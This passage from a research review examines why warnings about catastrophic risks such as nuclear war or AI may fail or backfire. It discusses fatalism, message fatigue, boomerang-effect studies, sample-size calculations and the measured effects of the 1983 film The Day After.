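Terror management theory is therefore a weak reason to avoid mentioning death in a warning. People may deny an extinction risk for many reasons, but the evidence that reminders of death are one of them has weakened as studies have grown larger.

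### Why a larger threat can make action seem pointless

In *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, Fuld and Nevin (1988) asked why so few people acted when many thought a nuclear war was likely and knew how terrible it would be. They traced this fatalism to a sense that one person's actions make no difference. They argued that teaching people about the danger was unlikely to work unless it also gave them a sense of personal efficacy.

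They added that people who see no difference between acting and not acting may also become worse at recognising real threats. A driver who ignores a warning about ice may soon find out whether it was true, but a citizen who ignores warnings of nuclear war for 30 years does not, because the absence of war could mean either that the warnings were false or that humanity was lucky.

Larger dangers make individual action seem less effective. A fixed contribution becomes a smaller share of the problem, and more people have to contribute before anything changes. Many of the largest dangers also either happen in full or not at all. A $50 donation to famine relief feeds somebody even if the famine continues, but $50 given to prevent nuclear war only slightly changes the probability of war, and the donor will almost certainly never know whether it helped.

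The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Fuld and Nevin based their analysis on decision theory. Peters and colleagues pooled six experiments and found that a more threatening message had no detectable effect on people who doubted the remedy. This fits the explanation, but the experiments concerned individual behaviour. A direct test would ask people to give the same amount of money for the same percentage reduction in a risk, and vary whether the disaster would kill a thousand people, a million or everyone. If people gave less as the death toll rose, the size of the threat itself would be discouraging them.

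### One citizen's decision

Consider a citizen who could spend 20 hours this year campaigning for a treaty on nuclear weapons or AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that her effort has a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference between the treaty passing and failing. Suppose also that the treaty would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives she saves is:

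1/100,000,000 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 0.8

If she cares only about her own survival, campaigning isn't worth her time. It improves her chance of living by 1 in 10 billion, which is worth a tenth of a cent if she values her life at $10 million. But if she values a stranger's life at even a thousandth of her own, her 20 hours are worth about $8,000, or $400 an hour.

The result depends heavily on her chance of making a difference, which nobody can estimate well. If that chance were 1 in 10 billion, her time would be worth $4 an hour. Campaigning might also do harm, for example by making the cause look extreme. If she were 90% as likely to sink the treaty as to save it, the original $400 an hour would fall to $40.

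Most people don't make this calculation, and it would feel strange if they did. A chance of 1 in 100 million feels like no chance at all, and 8 billion deaths don't feel 8,000 times as bad as a million. Psychologists discussed this numbness to large death tolls in the nuclear debate. A person who goes by feeling will therefore underestimate the expected harm. There are also good reasons to distrust the calculation. Anyone can make a cause look worthwhile by claiming large enough stakes, so a person who always followed such arguments would be easy to exploit.

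People also take part in politics for reasons other than expecting to affect the outcome. Millions vote in national elections although one vote almost never decides the result, often because they think it is their duty or want to support their side. Someone who ignores a campaign against extinction may never have asked whether her contribution would matter, and may ignore it because nobody she knows is involved.

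### Message fatigue

Message fatigue is the boredom and weariness people feel after hearing similar warnings too often. It can look like avoidance because people stop listening in both cases, but a tired listener isn't necessarily frightened. For example, someone might skip a tenth article about AI risk out of boredom, as they might a tenth article about pensions.

Few fear appeal experiments follow people beyond the day they see a message, so they provide little evidence about the effects of repeating a warning for decades, as campaigns against nuclear war or AI may do. Such warnings seem especially likely to cause fatigue, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and campaigns have few new events to report.

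Repeated warnings can also make a speaker less credible if people treat each quiet year as a false alarm. A quiet year is some evidence against the warning, but it may be weaker evidence than people think. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, there would be an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one, so 20 quiet years would be only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Over 69 years, the same annual risk would add up to about a 50% chance of war. Speakers who give a probability and a time period are easier to judge fairly than those who say that disaster is imminent.

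An experiment could separate fatigue from avoidance by sending people several warnings over a few months. Some people would get the same message each time and others would get new information, in either a mild or a frightening version. Fatigued people should ignore repeated messages, even mild ones, while people avoiding fear should ignore frightening messages, even those with new information.

### Despair or competing demands

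People may fail to act on a warning for reasons other than psychological defence. Someone may believe that AI is dangerous and that a campaign would help, and still do nothing because she has a job, two children and a sick father. A finding that most people did not act on a warning therefore doesn't show that it made them despair.

Asking people directly may not show whether a sense of futility keeps them from acting. A busy person might say that writing to a politician is pointless because that sounds better than admitting she never got round to it. People who haven't acted may also persuade themselves afterwards that acting was useless. Fuld and Nevin's explanation has the same problem, since people who do nothing about nuclear war might feel powerless because they have done nothing.

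Experiments that change one obstacle at a time would be more informative. Researchers could give everyone the same warning and then randomly offer some people a letter to their legislator that takes a minute to sign, others evidence that similar letters have changed policy, and others stronger evidence of the danger. They would then count the letters people sent. The explanations predict different results:

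| Reason for inaction | Effect of an easier letter | Effect of evidence that letters work | Effect of stronger evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Little | Little | More letters, if people trust the source |
| Avoidance | Little, because people skip the message | Little, for the same reason | Little, or more avoidance |
| Fatalism | Little | More letters | Little, or more despair |
| Competing demands | More letters | Little | Some, if the issue moves up people's priorities |

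The predictions are imperfect. A letter that takes a minute may also seem more likely to get a response if people assume many others will sign it, and some fatalists will sign to be polite. Asking for a second, more demanding action a month later would help to identify these fatalists.

Researchers could also look at what people do about other problems. Someone who volunteers at a food bank every weekend has some spare time, so if she ignores warnings about AI, she may doubt the remedy or think hunger is more urgent. Changes in free time would also be useful evidence. If competing demands explain most inaction, people should become more likely to act on a warning after they retire or their children leave home. Fatalists should not, because they would still think that acting is useless.

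## How often messages move people the opposite way

People who deny a danger or despair of preventing it may be no more hostile to the campaigner's cause than before. A boomerang effect is worse because it moves people away from the cause, so the campaigner would have done better to say nothing. Researchers have noticed such effects since at least 1944, when Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet described American voters who resented what they read or heard and moved the other way. How often this happens is harder to establish, because examples alone don't give a rate.

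### The evidence that messages backfire

Byrne and Hart (2009), in *The Boomerang Effect*, brought together scattered findings and described two routes to a boomerang. In the first, a message brings to mind an idea its author didn't intend. For example, a school that warns pupils how many of them drink may mainly teach them that drinking is normal. Byrne argued in a lecture that audiences remember unintended messages better than intended ones (Vinson, 2012, *Visiting lecturer presents research on negative advertising’s effect on memory*). A warning that AI could design new diseases might likewise leave some readers mostly impressed by the technology.

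On the second route, people understand the message and argue against it. The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, explain how this could leave people more convinced of their original view. People who meet an unwelcome claim search their memory for objections, and if they search hard enough, they end up with more reasons in mind for that view than they had at the start.

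Byrne and Hart's synthesis helps explain how messages boomerang. It can't show what share of messages boomerang, because it gathers studies that found the effect.

Nyhan and Reifler's experiments made famous the idea that corrections can backfire. In 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story about President George W. Bush defending the Iraq war. For some students, the story included a correction reporting that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the US invaded. Among conservatives, 32% of those who did not read the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 64% of those who did. Among other students, the correction reduced agreement from 22% to 13%. In a 2006 experiment with 197 students, a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue also backfired. Agreement with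 the claim among conservatives was 36% without the correction and 67% with it.

But the first result comes from only 33 conservatives, so the margin of error on the 32-point rise is about plus or minus 33 points. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq test in 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. A correction aimed at liberals, many of whom thought Bush had banned stem cell research, had no detectable effect on their beliefs. A fifth test, of a claim from a Michael Moore film, also found no notable effect. So two of the five corrections backfired, each in only one ideological group.

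### Larger tests

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrections on 52 issues. They chose polarised issues on which they would expect people to resist the facts. One correction answered a Republican congressman's attack on Obama's abortion policy by pointing out that abortions had fallen during Obama's first term. None of the corrections backfired. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

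Zero backfires in 52 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, by a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts). An earlier version of the study found one backfire among 36 issues, and according to Poynter (2016), it again concerned Iraqi weapons.

Correcting a fact is also different from changing an opinion. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, measured opinions in three experiments. They use "backlash" to mean what other researchers call a boomerang.

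In one experiment, researchers showed 2,122 Americans graphs about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The graphs hardly changed anyone's views on particular policies. But supporters of stricter gun laws became about 7 or 8 percentage points less likely to support them after seeing evidence that such laws fail, so their views moved toward the evidence rather than away from it.

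The second experiment used videos about the minimum wage. Opponents of an increase who watched two videos in favour of it wanted a wage about $0.60 higher than opponents who watched one video from each side. Supporters who watched two videos against it wanted a wage $1.70 lower.

The third experiment adapted a well-known 1979 study in which students for and against the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and reported moving further apart. Guess and Coppock also gave some people evidence that pointed in only one direction. Both supporters and opponents believed more strongly that the death penalty deters crime after two reports in favour than after two against, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their support for the death penalty itself changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects several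 of the published figures.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern is persuasive, although the 24 estimates aren't independent, because the same people answered more than one question. Only 11 of the effects were individually significant, so some groups may not have moved.

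Unlike these experiments, a 2017 study by Sara Pluviano and colleagues tried to frighten some participants. It gave 120 people different kinds of information about vaccines, and a fear appeal with photographs of sick, unvaccinated children seemed to strengthen false beliefs. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the study with 380 people in the UK, questioning them immediately and again a week later. They found no boomerang from the photographs or any other version. With about 76 people in each group, they could reliably have detected a medium-sized boomerang but not a small one.

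This evidence suggests that boomerangs are uncommon but do occur. Guess and Coppock cite two studies by Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues in which correcting a vaccine myth made people who already disliked or worried about vaccines less willing to get one. The second study found the same effect as the first with a different vaccine. Wood and Porter note that people in these studies accepted the correction, so a campaigner who measured only beliefs would have missed the drop in some people's willingness to vaccinate. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* also reports a few backfires, such as greater willingness to share some manipulative posts, but most were small. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results for fear appeals varied enough that some individual messages could have backfired.

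### Why the results changed

The most obvious difference is sample size. Nyhan and Reifler had 33 conservatives in their first experiment, while Wood and Porter had thousands of participants.

The later researchers also had less freedom to choose their analysis after seeing the results. Guess and Coppock preregistered two of their three experiments, publicly recording the design and planned analysis before collecting the data. In their second Iraq test, by contrast, Nyhan and Reifler looked for a backfire among people who called Iraq the country's most important problem, an analysis they describe as post hoc. Only eight of those people were right of centre. But Guess and Coppock's clearest result on gun control also came from an analysis outside their plan.

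The choice of issue could explain part of the difference, in which case the 2005 result was real but unusual. Iraq's weapons were a live political dispute in 2005, and Nyhan and Reifler suggest that by 2006 conservatives had found other reasons to support the war. They also changed the question. In 2005 they asked whether Iraq had had weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A student who believed in the weapons could take a report that there were none as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. The 2006 question did not mention hiding, and the backfire did not recur.

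Unreliable questions can also produce apparent boomerangs. If people answer a question about vaccines carelessly, some will give a higher number the second time, whatever they read in between. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked 388 people, and then another 532, to rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart. Some participants read corrections after their first ratings. No claim backfired more among people who read the correction than among those who didn't. The less consistently people rated a claim, the more it seemed to backfire (the correlations were −0.61 and −0.73). In 31 studies that Swire-Thompson and colleagues had reviewed earlier, half the measures consisted of a single question, and those measures produced 81% of the reported backfires.

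### How many people a test needs

An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. To reach 80% power for an effect of size d, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each group:

n = 16 / d²

The rule follows from the standard error of d (its typical error from chance), which is about √(2/n) with n people in each group. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 so that the experiment misses the effect only one time in five. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/d², which rounds to 16/d². Ecker and colleagues' calculation for a difference equivalent to d = 0.5 gave 64 people per group, the same number the rule gives.

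Researchers need a much larger sample to test for a boomerang effect in a subgroup. If a quarter of participants belong to that subgroup, researchers have to recruit four times as many people.

| Size of effect (d) | People needed per group | Total sample for two groups, if the subgroup is a quarter of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 512 |
| 0.29 (average fear appeal) | 190 | 1,520 |
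| 0.1 | 1,600 | 12,800 |

Nyhan and Reifler's 33 conservatives amount to about 16 per group, enough to reliably detect only an effect of one standard deviation. If the correction pushed conservatives the wrong way by only d = 0.1, an experiment of that size would find a significant boomerang about one time in 20. Any significant boomerang it found would exaggerate the effect, since with 16 people per group a difference has to reach about d = 0.7 to be significant.

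The size of each group matters more than the total. *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, a dissertation with the same subject and number of participants as Zhao and Fink's study, describes an experiment that divided 458 people into 18 groups of about 25. Researchers can combine groups to test broad differences, but a comparison of one kind of message with its control group could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.8 or larger.

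Checking many subgroups also produces false positives. If a message has no effect on anyone, each subgroup still has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant boomerang by luck. A researcher who checks ten separate subgroups has about a 22% chance of finding at least one. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, researchers have found backfires driven by people's worldviews only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. In climate research, the reported boomerangs are mostly among conservatives, but *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports weaker environmental intentions on the left.

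The rule also limits the evidence against boomerangs. Guess and Coppock had 718 opponents of gun control spread over three groups, enough to detect an effect of about 0.26 among them, so they could easily have missed a boomerang of 0.1.

### A message that works and backfires

A warning can persuade most people and still put off a minority. In this invented example, 10,000 people hear a warning about AI that calls for an international treaty. The first column of percentages shows what support would be if nobody had heard the warning.

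| Group | People | Support without warning | Support with warning | Change in supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the campaigners | 8,000 | 50% | 56% | +480 |
| Distrust the campaigners | 2,000 | 30% | 20% | −200 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 46% | 48.8% | +280 |

Campaigners can truthfully say that the warning worked, because it gained the treaty 280 supporters, and critics that it backfired, because a third of the treaty's supporters among distrustful people abandoned it. A campaign trying to win a referendum should probably issue the warning, but one that needs votes from legislators elected by distrustful people might do better with a different message or messenger.

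*Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites a real case in which telling people about others' energy saving worked with liberals but may have backfired with conservatives.

An ordinary experiment would probably miss the boomerang in the table. A fall from 30% to 20% is equivalent to a d of about 0.23, so by the rule each group needs roughly 300 distrustful people, which means 1,500 people in total per group. An experiment with 200 people per group would include only about 40 distrustful people in each. The overall gain is even harder to detect, because it is equivalent to a d of less than 0.06. Researchers could therefore run a well-conducted experiment on this warning and wrongly report that it had no effect on anyone.

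### Warnings outside the laboratory

In public life, people choose what they see, and Guess and Coppock cite research showing that many prefer entertainment to news. The distrustful people in the table might never watch a documentary about AI risk, in which case it couldn't put them off. But they might hear about it from a commentator who mocks it, and its effect on them would then depend largely on what the commentator said.

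Surveys can't easily measure the effect of warnings that people choose to hear, because people who already oppose regulation may also notice more warnings. Researchers could instead assign some people to watch a warning and let others choose between the warning and something else. That would show how people who normally avoid warnings respond when they see one.

Opponents also reply to messages, and Guess and Coppock's experiment on the minimum wage gives some idea of what happens when people hear both sides. People who watched two videos against an increase wanted a minimum wage of $8.67 on average, and those who watched two in favour wanted $10.93. Those who watched one of each wanted about $9.63, fairly close to the $9.23 average among people who saw neither side's case. The reply mostly cancelled the original message instead of reversing it. These people saw only one video from each side,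 though, and Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence might push people's views further apart where the two sides routinely insult each other.

### Organised backlash

A boomerang changes an individual's mind, whereas an organised backlash can happen without anyone changing their mind. Opponents respond to a campaign by raising money, lobbying, founding groups or passing laws against it. For example, a warning may lead an AI company that already opposed a treaty to start spending money to defeat it.

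Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 distrustful people in the table would have written to their legislators against the treaty without the warning, and that 100 do so after hearing it. A survey would still show 280 more supporters of the treaty, but legislators would receive 80 more letters against it. If the new supporters didn't write, the legislators might reasonably conclude that the public had turned against the treaty.

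A laboratory experiment can't detect this kind of backlash, even with a very large sample. It usually measures opinions, and only for days or weeks, whereas opponents may take months to organise. Guess and Coppock followed up two of their experiments after at least 10 days, which is long for this research. A more basic problem is that the treatment and control groups live in the same country. If a warning provokes an advertising campaign or a hostile law, both groups experience it, so comparing them can't show its effect.

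Studies of public opinion have the same gap. Guess and Coppock cite research by Benjamin Bishin and colleagues, who used experiments and surveys over time and found no evidence that advances in gay rights had turned the American public against them. This is good evidence against a boomerang among the general public, but it doesn't show whether opponents raised more money or won more votes in legislatures.

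To measure organised backlash, researchers could randomly choose which towns receive a campaign, then count letters, donations and new groups on both sides in all the towns. They would also need some towns to hear the proposal without the frightening warning, since a company threatened by a treaty might fight it however calmly campaigners described the danger. A national warning reaches every town, so researchers can only compare the periods before and after it, and much else may have changed between them.

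## The Day After: measured effects of a 1983 film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war devastates Kansas City and many of the survivors around Lawrence, Kansas, die of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched. According to Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties because they thought the film would win converts. Conservative commentators predicted hysteria, and the White House communications director, David Gergen, said that it would leave many people feeling hopeless. According to Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, the American Psychiatric Association, two associations of children's doctors and ABC itself warned of possible psychiatric side effects,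 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff to deal with them.

The film described a threat without recommending anything, so strictly it was not a fear appeal. Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who conceived it, called it apolitical. ABC refused to carry an advertisement for a toll-free number, 800-NUCLEAR, during the broadcast or for 48 hours afterwards. Viewers who wanted a remedy had to find one in the surrounding publicity. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear doctors' group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. Witte's model predicts that a vivid threat with no remedy will push people who already feel powerless into denial or avoidance, so the film was an unusually large, though uncontrolled, test of that prediction.

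### Opinions on nuclear policy

For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They found that the film had not transformed people's views of armaments or nuclear war. Messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups also showed no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons. The only unexpected result was a gain for President Reagan, which they called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

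Other polls gave similar results. Overpeck cites one by George Washington University, probably from the same project, in which support for a freeze stayed the same. *Time* magazine reported another in which support for Reagan's nuclear policies rose after the film and people thought nuclear war less likely. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, notes that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling, so the film may not have caused all of that drop.

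The main strength of polling people twice in one evening is that almost nothing else can happen between the two surveys, but it also gave them no time to talk the film over. The design also can't separate the film's effects from those of the special edition of *Viewpoint*, ABC's discussion programme, that the network broadcast immediately afterwards. It opened with an interview with the secretary of state, George Shultz, who agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that this had been the basis of American policy for decades. People who answered the telephone after the interview may have been reacting to Shultz rather than to the film.

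Whether Reagan's gain was a boomerang depends partly on the film's purpose. ABC claimed no political aim, but the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that the network was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". A gain for Reagan was the opposite of what Meyer wanted. But a frightened viewer could sensibly have accepted everything in the film and concluded that the country needed a strong president. The film left viewers to choose a remedy, and the government offered one within minutes of the film's end.

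Support for a freeze also had little room to grow. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, puts support at 77% if the Soviet Union froze its weapons too. The remaining 23% had already heard several years of arguments for a freeze and had rejected the idea or stayed undecided. Even David Craig, who wrote a book on the film's influence, told the Boston broadcaster GBH that the film caused only a "nominal shift" in public opinion, since most people already favoured disarmament.

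The polls could also have missed a small shift. Suppose pollsters had questioned 1,000 people before the film and another 1,000 after it, and about 78% of each group favoured a freeze. The margin of error on the difference would be about 3.6 percentage points, so the film could have converted 3% of American adults, or about 5 million people, without a detectable change in the polls. The polls are good evidence against the mass conversion that campaigners hoped for and conservatives feared, but they can't rule out a shift as small as 3%.

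William Adams, one of the researchers on the 1983 telephone surveys, later studied *Amerika*, a series shown on American television in February 1987. It depicted a Soviet occupation whose troops travelled under a United Nations flag. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports that 49% of Adams's sample thought the UN was doing a good job before the series, and 50% of those he questioned again thought so afterwards. *The Day After* and *Amerika* had opposite politics and were both heavily publicised, but the opinions they seemed most likely to change barely changed.

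### Salience, gloom and intentions

The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak argued in *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) that pollsters had concentrated on attitudes to government policy and so missed changes in how people thought and felt about nuclear war. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards.

They found substantial changes on many measures:

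- Nuclear war became more salient, meaning that it came to mind more readily or ranked higher among people's concerns.
- People thought they had less chance of surviving a nuclear war, and were less keen to survive one.
- Their emotional reactions to the idea of nuclear war became more passive.
- They had less confidence that their own political actions could help to prevent a war.
- They were nevertheless more likely to say that they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. This was especially true of people who had watched the film.

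The last two results are hard to reconcile with Witte's model. People felt less able to prevent a war, yet they said they planned to do more about it. The questions about efficacy and intentions may have measured different things. Someone may doubt that her letter will prevent a war and still want to write it, because she thinks she ought to or because her friends are writing too. Another possible explanation is that people who had just watched the film felt awkward telling an interviewer that they planned to do nothing.

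People also don't always do what they intend. Crossen and colleagues looked for messages to politicians and campaign groups and found no surge. The two results are compatible if many people meant to act but too few did, or did so too slowly, to show up in the counts. Schofield and Pavelchak's finding is therefore better evidence that the film and the publicity didn't paralyse people than that they mobilised them.

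The changes in viewers do not amount to clinical despair. Preferring not to survive a nuclear war is different from wanting to die, and may be a reasonable response to learning what survival would involve. The fall in efficacy matters more to a campaigner, because a movement that depends on repeated effort is somewhat weakened when its supporters become more worried and less convinced that they can make a difference, even if they are briefly more willing to help.

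According to Overpeck, a 1985 study by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also supports the view that the film had little effect on policy opinions, although the film made nuclear war seem a more important concern to many viewers.

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak recorded occurred across the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. They took this as a sign that the controversy contributed to the film's impact. If so, the critics who denounced the film on television helped draw attention to its subject. Overpeck likewise attributes the size of the audience, which was tens of millions larger than forecast, partly to the controversy.

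### Viewers, non-viewers and people interviewed twice

Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, hypothesized that the film would make people less inclined to try to stop nuclear war because it frightened them without showing them a way to remove the threat. This is very close to Witte's later theory. The researchers gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after they watched the film, and to another 316 students who had not seen it.

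After watching The Day After, viewers mostly felt more negative about nuclear weapons. Non-viewers became more favourable to nuclear war, while viewers did not. Steyaert suggests that the publicity led non-viewers to imagine a nuclear war less terrible than the one viewers had seen.

If that explanation is right, it is a problem for anyone who warns of catastrophe, because many people encounter a campaign only through a headline or an argument between commentators, and they may picture the danger as milder than the campaigners do. But the evidence is thin. Steyaert acknowledges that most comparable studies of the film did not find the same result, and names only two that seem to support it, one of them an early report by Schofield and Pavelchak. The non-viewers were also students who had skipped the most discussed television programme of the year, and they may have differed from the viewers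 in ways unrelated to imagination.

The sample was also small, with only 63 viewers. If students' answers before and after the film correlated at about 0.5, a sample of that size would reliably detect only a change of about d = 0.35 or more, so Steyaert could have missed a modest fall in viewers' willingness to oppose nuclear war.

All the studies of the broadcast share a more basic problem, because nobody could randomly assign Americans to watch it. Politics influenced who chose to watch. Nuclear freeze groups invited their neighbours to viewing parties, while prominent conservatives told their followers that the film was propaganda. Others stayed away because newspapers and schools had warned them it would be upsetting.

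An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers question the same people before and after the film, and find these percentages intending to sign a petition against nuclear weapons:

| Group | Before the film | After the film | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the film | 30% | 42% | +12 |
| Did not watch | 20% | 27% | +7 |

The increase was 12 points among viewers, 5 points more than among non-viewers. That 5-point difference measures the film's effect only if both groups would have changed equally without the film. This is doubtful, because people who choose to watch a film about nuclear war may already be getting more worried about it.

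The 7 points among non-viewers are ambiguous too. They could come from the controversy, as Schofield and Pavelchak believed, or from other news. Reagan had sent troops into Grenada a few weeks earlier, and on 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan had written in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. The first interview could also be the cause, because a person who has spent half an hour answering questions about nuclear war may notice the subject more over the following weeks and answer differently the second time, whether or not they saw the film.

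Researchers can check whether a first interview changes people's later answers by interviewing some people only after the film. If their answers are similar to those of people interviewed twice, the first interview probably made little difference. But this comparison can't separate the film's effects from those of other news.

The first interview may also have come too late to measure how worried people were before the publicity. *Newsweek* and *Time* had both covered the row over the film by 24 October, and Schofield and Pavelchak began their survey in early November. Some people had presumably already become more worried, which would make the measured changes smaller than the real ones. The studies therefore have biases in both directions, and their designs give no way to tell which is larger.

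After the broadcast, researchers had no comparison group that the film hadn't reached, because more than half of American adults had seen it and most of the others had probably heard about it. Researchers could show the film to a random half of a group of students in a laboratory, but that would measure the effect of viewing alone, without the weeks of argument that seem to have produced much of the broadcast's effect.

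### Distress

The expected psychiatric emergency did not happen. Overpeck reports that the telephone lines set up to help distraught viewers stayed mostly quiet. An operator in the Washington area said they had expected panic, but people had responded thoughtfully. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, most of them supportive. Some people found the film very hard to watch. One viewer in Houston reported nearly passing out, and pupils at a Catholic high school in Maryland seemed too numb to discuss the film the next day. Many newspaper stories opened with viewers like these, even when people mentioned later had taken the film calmly.

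Much of this evidence consists of anecdotes and call counts because, as Daniel and colleagues complained, hardly anyone had systematically documented the film's psychological effects. Quiet telephone lines are good evidence against mass panic but weak evidence about milder unhappiness, because people who feel gloomy for a week do not usually call a hotline. The predicted panic did not occur, but Schofield and Pavelchak's survey did detect a milder reaction, which they described as depressive in nature, so the prediction of hopelessness was partly right.

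People worried most about the film's effect on children. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, issued its first parent advisory, urging parents not to let children watch unattended. On the night after the broadcast, researchers telephoned parents of children aged 3 to 18 and found that the film had not been very upsetting overall, though it had upset older children more than younger ones. The researchers had predicted that difference because the film's horror depends on understanding what a nuclear war would mean, and a small child mostly sees explosions. Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986), in their paper *The Day After*, likewise argued that children's fears of nuclear war should vary with their stage of development.

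The parents who had kept their children from watching were more likely than the others to have been upset by the film themselves, and may have been judging by their own reactions. Because of their choice, the children who saw the film were not a random group and perhaps included fewer who were likely to be frightened. Parents could also report only the distress they noticed.

Few researchers looked for lasting effects. Six months later, the *New York Times* reported on high-school students discussing how the film had affected them. One said it would influence their first vote. Another said he and his friends thought it was a flop and had stopped talking about it within days. A professor of pediatrics and psychiatry told the paper that the warnings about depression had been exaggerated.

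### Reagan's reaction

The strongest claims for the film's influence concern Reagan, who watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before the public saw it. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He did not know whether it would help the "anti nukes". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war.

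Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. By early 1984 he was making conciliatory speeches, and his administration was pursuing closer diplomatic ties and disarmament summits. In the GBH interview, Craig went further, saying that, according to historians, the film itself led to the reversal.

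Reagan's diary offers little evidence that the film changed his nuclear policy. On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" by arguing that it showed why they must keep doing what they were doing. Shultz made that case on *Viewpoint*, and two days after the broadcast Reagan told reporters that the film contained nothing they didn't already know. The conclusion in the title of Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* is a fair reading of October and November 1983.

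The same diary entry contains better clues to why Reagan softened. He wrote that the Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack, and he and Shultz discussed how to open channels to Moscow. An article in the Bangor Daily News (2013) attributes this change of mind to a war scare. In early November, NATO had rehearsed the steps leading to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders may have mistaken it for preparations for a real attack, and a British spy in the KGB had reported how frightened they were.

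Also on 18 November, Reagan received a briefing on the American plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". Craig quotes him as saying later that the sequence of events in the briefing paralleled the film in several ways. This is probably the best evidence that the film mattered. The film may have helped Reagan picture what the generals were describing. But he had asked for the plan in October 1981, long before he saw the film, and Craig writes that Reagan was already a nuclear abolitionist whose staff had helped to hide his view. The film can hardly have converted him, though it may have made the view more pressing.

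Reagan's policy did not change at once. According to Overpeck, he still insisted on placing new Pershing II and Tomahawk missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed arms talks. Overpeck also cites Reagan's 1990 memoirs, where Reagan wrote that the film helped persuade him that nobody could win a nuclear war. His remedy was to speed up research on missile defence, which the freeze movement had not asked for. To show that the film changed policy, historians would need a document from the following winter in which Reagan or one of his advisers linked a particular decision to it.

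## Nuclear fear and political action in the 1980s

The television film *The Day After* was one of many warnings about nuclear war in the 1980s. Doctors told audiences what a bomb would do to their own city, and scientists predicted that smoke from burning cities would freeze the planet. Campaigners hoped these warnings would move people to act, while some psychologists suspected they were making people numb. The surveys suggest that most Americans already believed a nuclear war would be terrible and kept doing very little about it, though the warnings had not made them numb.

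### What most adults believed, felt and did

Fiske drew on more than 50 studies, mostly surveys, to describe how the typical American adult responded to the threat of nuclear war. The typical adult thought a nuclear war was fairly unlikely within ten years but more likely within a lifetime. People put the lifetime chance at about one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. When asked to picture the war, they described ruined buildings and barren land more often than dead or injured people, and about two-thirds of what they described was abstract, such as "utter destruction". Few expected to survive, and the share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s.

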